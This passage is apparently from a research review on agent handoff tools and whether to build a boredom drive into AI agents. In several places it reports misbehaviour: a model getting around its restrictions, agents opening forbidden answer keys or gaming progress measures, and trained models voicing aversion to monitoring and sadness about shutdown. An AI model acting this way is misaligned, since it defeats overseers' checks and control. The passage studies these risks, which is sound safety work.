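These rates are much lower than the 64.9% that Jha and colleagues found, probably in large part because Chen and colleagues counted only five kinds of unsafe request. They never detected one before the agent had enough evidence to stop, partly because their definition of enough evidence usually required the agent to try an ordinary fix first. Even so, a harness that intervened once the agent had that evidence could have prevented all the unsafe requests they detected in cases where outside help was needed.

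The benefit varied between models. Gemini 3.5 Flash made unsafe requests in 18.0% of these runs without the tool and about 4.4% with it, but it still accounted for 24 of the 29 unsafe runs that remained. Qwen3-Coder-30B handed off only 19.7% of the problems that required outside help. In a separate test with this model, the harness checked for signs of an obstacle and reminded the agent to review what it could still do, and handoffs rose from 16.3% to 42.5%. When an agent handed off correctly, the researchers removed the obstacle and let it continue, and the share of blocked tasks it completed rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Stopping to ask for help can therefore make an agent more useful as well as safer, if someone responds.

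The handoff tool had little effect on tasks without obstacles, where no model's success rate changed by more than four percentage points. Its main drawback was that agents sometimes handed off temporary faults. In ten runs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra, the agent handed off a problem that would have cleared after two failed calls. Terra's success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. A harness could reduce premature handoffs by requiring a few retries before it accepts one, at least for faults that often clear by themselves.

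A handoff is also useful only if the person receiving it can continue the work. A language model judged 74.1% of the agents' reports on lasting obstacles sufficient for this. Nearly all the reports identified the obstacle and the help the agent needed, but 35.7% did not fully describe what the agent had already changed or tested. The form an agent fills in when it stops should therefore include a field for this information.

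## The case for and against building a boredom drive into capable agents

The handoff tool that Chen and colleagues tested depended on someone foreseeing that agents would get stuck, and nobody can foresee every way a task might stall. An agent with a boredom drive would have a reason to leave any task that had stopped yielding anything, including kinds that no rule mentions.

### What a drive might add

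The philosopher Andreas Elpidorou argues in Scientific American's *What Happens if an AI Gets Bored?* that autonomous learning agents need boredom. Without it, an agent might keep learning the same fact or sit idle with no plan to do anything else. Elpidorou sees boredom as an alarm combined with a push, and thinks any machine that performs this function is bored.

Danckert and Elpidorou use the example of a dark room to show how boredom could prompt exploration. An agent whose only goal is to predict its surroundings could succeed by staying in the room, where nothing unexpected happens. Boredom would drive it out once it had nothing left to learn there. They expect robots that can get bored to be "less efficient workers, but more independent learners".

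Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, make a related case for functional welfare, their term for behavior that resembles signs of high or low welfare and varies with how well a model represents itself as doing. They argue that such states respond to context better than fixed procedures do, and so could help a model decide whether to persist, change its approach or give up. This is a good argument for something that works without an explicit rule, but it rests mainly on an analogy with people.

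Other proposals come closer to building a drive. *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) sets out a research agenda for curiosity-driven agents that would divide a limited budget among observing, acting and thinking. *Artificial Id* (2026) proposes coupling a general-purpose reasoner to an adaptive drive that persists across tasks, and placing both inside a boundary meant to keep the system aligned. Its experiments test the drive without the reasoner or the boundary.

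Abd Rabuh and abou-foul (2026), in *Can Boredom be Computational?*, suggest an idle state inspired by boredom, in which an agent with nothing to do would review past decisions, simulate alternatives and prepare for future work. They haven't tested the idea, and it may not require boredom. *IdleSpec* (2026) describes agents that draft plans while they wait for a tool to respond. This planning, triggered by the wait itself, improved their performance on several benchmarks.

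A boredom drive might also limit single-minded pursuit of a goal. The OpenAI model that got around its restrictions took about an hour, and a bored agent might have quit before then. But an agent that gets bored with the permitted approach may try a forbidden one, as Qwen3.6-27B did when it gave up on honest fixes.

### Whether exploring requires boredom

In 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued that an efficient agent wouldn't necessarily have anything like human boredom. Any agent with a goal must divide its effort between exploring (looking for better methods) and exploiting (using the best method it has found). Boredom evolved because it made people explore, but people now value novelty for its own sake. Yudkowsky contrasted them with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would look for better methods at first, look less as improvements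 became rarer, and eventually repeat its best method forever.

Suppose the machine makes 100 paperclips an hour. If it spends an hour searching instead, it has a 10% chance of finding a method that makes 5 more per hour. The search means making 100 fewer paperclips now, but it adds an average of half a paperclip for every hour that remains, so it is worthwhile only if more than 200 hours remain. If the chance of an improvement falls to 1%, more than 2,000 hours must remain. The machine can therefore decide when to explore and when to stop by comparing expected output, without a built-in preference for novelty.

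Tim Tyler replied to this argument that the machine stops exploring only because it has exhausted its options. While most options are still untried, any efficient searcher will avoid returning to the same ones, which Tyler considers the main behavior that boredom produces. On this view, boredom is instrumentally useful to any efficient optimizer. Yudkowsky later accepted that an ideal reasoner has a standard solution to the tradeoff, but said it would lead to a future that people would find boring and worthless.

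Tyler and Yudkowsky mostly mean different things by boredom. For Tyler, it is a signal that another attempt of the same kind is worth little, and it fades when there is nothing better to find. The boredom Yudkowsky values is a drive that persists even when repetition is the best policy. Tyler shows why an agent that searches well will often seem bored, and Yudkowsky shows that such an agent need not want novelty. Neither argument gives a developer much reason to add the drive, unless the agent is so bad at estimating the value of exploring that a crude push toward novelty would work better.

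Yudkowsky's main concern was what would make the future worth having. An AI could help people enjoy novel and varied lives without wanting novelty for itself.

### Dull work that has to be done

Important work can be boring. Danckert and Elpidorou mention operating military drones, which demands sustained attention. They also describe an experiment in which lapses of attention predicted later boredom, and boredom predicted later lapses. Robots already replace people in monotonous jobs partly because people make mistakes in them. A robot with a boredom drive might make the same mistakes.

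Suppose an agent checks a security log every hour. Each check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing an intrusion, and catching one is worth 5,000 points, so a check is worth 5 points on average. If the best alternative is worth 2 points, the agent should keep checking. But each check provides only about 0.011 bits of information on average, roughly a ninetieth as much as a coin toss, so a boredom drive that responds to low information would push the agent away from the log.

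The best answer is to make the drive respond to opportunity cost instead of information. The agent would then keep checking the log if it valued the checks correctly. But an agent that values them correctly already has a reason to stay, so the drive adds little.

A developer could also exempt some work from boredom, such as monitoring, checking and reporting. Yudkowsky similarly thought people shouldn't get bored with breathing, or with changing their beliefs in response to evidence. Exemptions would protect the chosen tasks, but someone would have to predict which dull tasks will matter, and the drive was supposed to help where nobody had made such predictions.

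### The rising cost of obedience

As an agent becomes more capable, it gives up more by doing what it is told. Suppose an agent is assigned filing worth 4 points a minute, and its best alternative is worth 3. A later version can write software worth 40 points a minute. The filing is still worth 4, but its opportunity cost has risen from 3 points a minute to 40.

Danckert and Elpidorou call rule-breaking a rational response to rising opportunity costs. They cite several studies in which people prone to boredom were more likely to break social distancing rules during the pandemic. These people also tended to have low self-control, so boredom may not have been the cause. In the Scientific American article, Elpidorou worries that an advanced AI's demand for engagement could grow faster than its opportunities to be engaged. Anyone who wanted to confine such a system would then also have to keep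 it engaged.

Leaving unauthorized tasks out of the calculation avoids much of this problem. If the only other authorized task is worth 3 points a minute, the opportunity cost of filing stays at 3. A harness can easily do this when it calculates the signal itself.

It is harder to be sure that a drive will keep an agent within the same limit. Training shapes what an agent seeks, and unauthorized activities may relieve its boredom just as well as authorized ones. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (2026) warns that an agent with genuine intrinsic motivation might enjoy tasks that are useless or far from what people asked for, and could escape human control as a result.

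Developers could test for curiosity beyond the authorized scope, which *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) counts as a risk factor. The paper measures it partly with multiple-choice questions that trade off exploring unknown content against safety. A good score would be only modest reassurance, since models that choose well in an abstract problem can still choose badly when they have to do the work.

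### Ways to quiet the signal

An agent can also relieve boredom without accomplishing anything. Simulated agents that seek surprise can get stuck watching static. A study described in Texas A&M University's *Feeling bored?* (2025) found that boredom leads people to seek new experiences even when they are unpleasant. According to Danckert and Elpidorou, people left alone with their thoughts in an empty room gave themselves electric shocks they had earlier said they would pay to avoid.

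A software agent might exploit how the harness measures progress. It can split its report into twenty files if the harness counts new files, or set easier milestones if the harness counts completed ones.

To prevent this, a developer can keep the measure outside the agent's control and count only results that are hard to fake, such as passing tests the agent can't edit. That removes the simplest ways to cheat, but the measure can still be flawed.

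Modgil (2026), in *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, used a program to estimate, from records of five coding runs, how frustrated a human developer would have been. Estimated frustration passed the warning threshold by the 21st action at the latest and never came back down, so the warning was on for 39% to 80% of each run. Modgil first attributed this to the agents, which seemed not to recover from setbacks. A later correction traced it to the program, which had no rule for lowering frustration and never let it fade with time.

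When the number is used as a signal, a fault like this produces a useless alarm, which the developer can fix or ignore. If the same number drove the agent's boredom, nothing the agent did would reduce that boredom, and it would always have a reason to abandon good work. In the run that Modgil studied most closely, the agent eventually fixed the bug.

Asking people when the agent should have paused doesn't provide a clear standard either. Three annotators reviewed the 56 actions of that run and flagged 8, 6 and 15 of them, but all three never flagged the same action. One run is too little to generalize from, but a developer who trained a boredom drive on one person's judgments might be copying that person's quirks.

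Pressure from lack of progress could also encourage shortcuts. Jhaveri and colleagues rejected answers from Google's Gemma 3 27B seven times, then gave the model a chance to misbehave, for example by opening a forbidden answer key. It misbehaved 65% of the time, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies, and almost all of the increase came from reading answer keys. Internal measures of frustration and desperation predicted the misbehavior, but strengthening those states didn't reproduce it. The rejections caused more rule-breaking, but it is unclear whether frustration was the reason.

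### Effects beyond the training tasks

Training an agent to dislike unproductive work could change how it behaves elsewhere. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes an experiment in which Chua and colleagues trained models on text that claimed consciousness. The models then expressed preferences that the text hadn't mentioned, including sadness about shutdown, an aversion to having their reasoning monitored, and a desire for autonomy. They remained cooperative on practical tasks, and the effect was smaller in two open models than in GPT-4.1. A model trained to act bored might similarly pick up resentment of supervision and a wish for freedom, since these often go with boredom in human writing, though the experiment didn't involve training a boredom drive.

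Training a boredom drive with a plain numerical penalty instead of emotional language may not prevent side effects. Jhaveri and colleagues cite work in which training a model to solve a maze, with no emotional content, strengthened an existing internal pattern that tracked how well things were going. Changing the strength of that pattern also changed the model's confidence and how often it refused harmless requests.

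Attempts to improve a model's emotional responses can have side effects too. When Jhaveri and colleagues trained Gemma towards a joyful persona, it became less frustrated but caught 24.5% of planted errors, down from 40.5%. A different method, which combined calmly narrated solutions with practice at finding and fixing mistakes, lowered frustration without this damage. Developers may therefore be able to prevent some side effects, but only if they look for them. A boredom drive meant for coding would need testing on monitoring, refusing requests and accepting shutdown.

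### What agents do without a task

The risk of a boredom drive depends heavily on what an agent does after it leaves its task. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave six models memory, a way to message an operator, and instructions to do what they wanted. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. In 7 of the 18 runs, the agent set itself a project, such as designing an algorithm inspired by ants. In 4 it ran experiments on its own thinking, and in 7 it mostly philosophized about its own nature. GPT-5 and o3 always chose projects, and Claude Opus 4.1 always philosophized.

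No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to continue after its session ended. That is mildly reassuring, but the agents could do nothing outside the experiment except message the operator. The prompt also told them to explore, so the runs are weak evidence of what agents would do without that instruction.

Later studies that gave agents more to act on found much less initiative. Kozachek and Srivastava (2026), in *Read and Ignore*, put ten models in simulated public-service workplaces, such as a hospital planning its staffing. In the 1,800 runs without a definite task, agents nearly always read the records, but they created a document or task of their own in only 19% of runs. In 80% of runs, the agent wrote nothing and continued until it ran out of turns or time, often rereading the same files. About a third of the time, it said it needed an instruction, though it had no way to ask for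 one.

Agents rarely tested their limits, and they did so less often when they had real material to read (0.34 turns per run, compared with 0.87 in a nearly empty file system). However, most of the ten models were small or fairly old. When told to look at the files and see what needed doing, the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on at least one open problem in 87% of runs and wrote something that contradicted the records in 35%.

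*OpenLife* (2026) likewise found that agents in an open-ended world mostly reacted to messages and started little themselves, which may be partly because their original prompt told them they had no independent goals. Strix, an AI agent that writes on its developer's blog, reports in *What Happens When You Leave an AI Alone?* that GPT-4o-mini fell into repetition when it was given only an invitation to follow its curiosity. Strix calls this "boredom", but a bored agent would do something else, so the repetition is closer to a lack of boredom. Giving the model a persona reduced the repetition in one test, but two other personas did not reduce it in another.

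A boredom drive would probably turn some of this idleness into activity. That would help only if the activity were useful, and a user may prefer an agent that waits. Kozachek and Srivastava's university chose Mistral-Small-2603, one of the least productive models in the study, as an assistant to advise on admissions. That model wrote few files, but none contradicted the records.

### Whether a drive has to be unpleasant

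Human boredom works partly because it is unpleasant. If an AI system could suffer, giving it a similar state might harm it, and nobody knows how to tell whether it can. Suffering requires both consciousness and a valenced state, meaning one that is good or bad to be in. McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, suggests asking the easier question of whether an AI has states that would feel bad if it were conscious. Researchers can look for such states without deciding whether the AI is conscious, just as they can rule out color experience in a shark that can't distinguish colors without deciding whether sharks are conscious. Developers can then avoid building those states.

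A boredom drive is an obvious candidate for a state that could involve suffering, because its purpose is to make the agent want to escape its situation. A penalty in training might not be enough to create such a state. But if a signal without that drive can prompt the agent to switch tasks just as well, a developer loses little by avoiding the risk.

Agarwal and Edelman (2020), in *Functionally Effective Conscious AI Without Suffering*, give a reason developers might want negative states anyway. They cite simulations of evolution in which alternating happiness and unhappiness motivated agents better than happiness alone. They also follow the philosopher Thomas Metzinger in describing suffering as a negative state that one can't wish away. To stop an agent from quieting its boredom, a developer would make the agent unable to turn it off, but that would also make the boredom a form of suffering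 if the agent were conscious.

Agarwal and Edelman propose that a conscious machine could keep its negative states without suffering if it learned not to identify with the self that has them, as some meditators try to do. The proposal is highly speculative, and developers currently have no way to check whether it worked.

A simpler idea is to replace penalties with smaller rewards. Suppose that an agent has $T$ minutes available and works for $N$ of them, earning $r_t$ in minute $t$. Adding a constant $c$ to every working minute makes stopping less attractive, unless the agent also receives $c$ for every minute it leaves unused. With both changes, its total is

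$$\sum_{t=1}^{N}(r_t + c) + c\,(T-N) = \sum_{t=1}^{N} r_t + cT$$

The extra $cT$ is the same no matter when the agent stops, so its best choice doesn't change. For example, if a dull minute earns −1 and stopping earns 0, the agent should stop. Adding 2 points only to working minutes would make a dull minute worth +1, and the agent would never stop. If unused minutes also earn 2 points, the agent stops as before, even though both rewards are now positive.

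Negative numbers are therefore unnecessary, but removing them may not remove any suffering. *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) calls it absurd that minus signs should separate happiness from suffering. Without the negative numbers, a robot that behaved exactly as before would still call for help when injured. Calculating the signal in the harness is a more convincing solution, because the agent then doesn't need any state that it wants to escape.

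An agent may still have a state like boredom even if nobody builds one in. Nobody designed Gemma to be frustrated, but when Jhaveri and colleagues rejected its answers to ordinary requests four times, another model rated the frustration in its final reply at 4.58 out of 10 on average, compared with 0.33 in similar conversations without rejection. Jhaveri and colleagues advise against training such states away entirely, partly because this might only hide them.

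### Comparing the designs

The three designs give people different amounts of control:

| | Leaving rule | Boredom signal | Boredom drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the alternatives | The developer or user | The developer chooses what the signal counts, and the model may weigh other options | Training influences them, but the agent may find others |
| Who can inspect and change the threshold | Anyone with access to the instructions or harness settings | The same people, if the harness calculates the signal and applies a threshold | Researchers, using tests or the model's activations, and developers, mainly by retraining |
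| What happens after leaving | Whatever the rule specifies | The model decides, unless a rule limits it | The agent looks for something that relieves its boredom |

A rule is the easiest to inspect but the most likely to fail in situations its author didn't foresee. A signal can cover more situations because it can respond to any stalled task whose progress it measures, so it offers much of the flexibility that makes a drive attractive. The drive's remaining advantage is that it might make an agent act even when nobody has set up a response to the signal, but setting one up takes far less work than training a new motive and testing its side effects.

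A designer can also use a signal to decide when an agent should leave a task and a rule to limit what it does next. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent with such a rule. It began choosing its own work after its user had been away for 30 minutes, but its policy allowed only inspection, reporting, building tools and reversible maintenance. It couldn't publish anything, make payments or change the system destructively. Such an agent can use idle time without needing to find it unpleasant.

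A boredom drive is easier to justify in a simulation where the agent's only purpose is to explore. The agent has no vital work to neglect and no user to disobey, and if it gets stuck on something useless, the researcher can restart it. The welfare question would still apply if the agent were complex enough for anyone to think it might be conscious.
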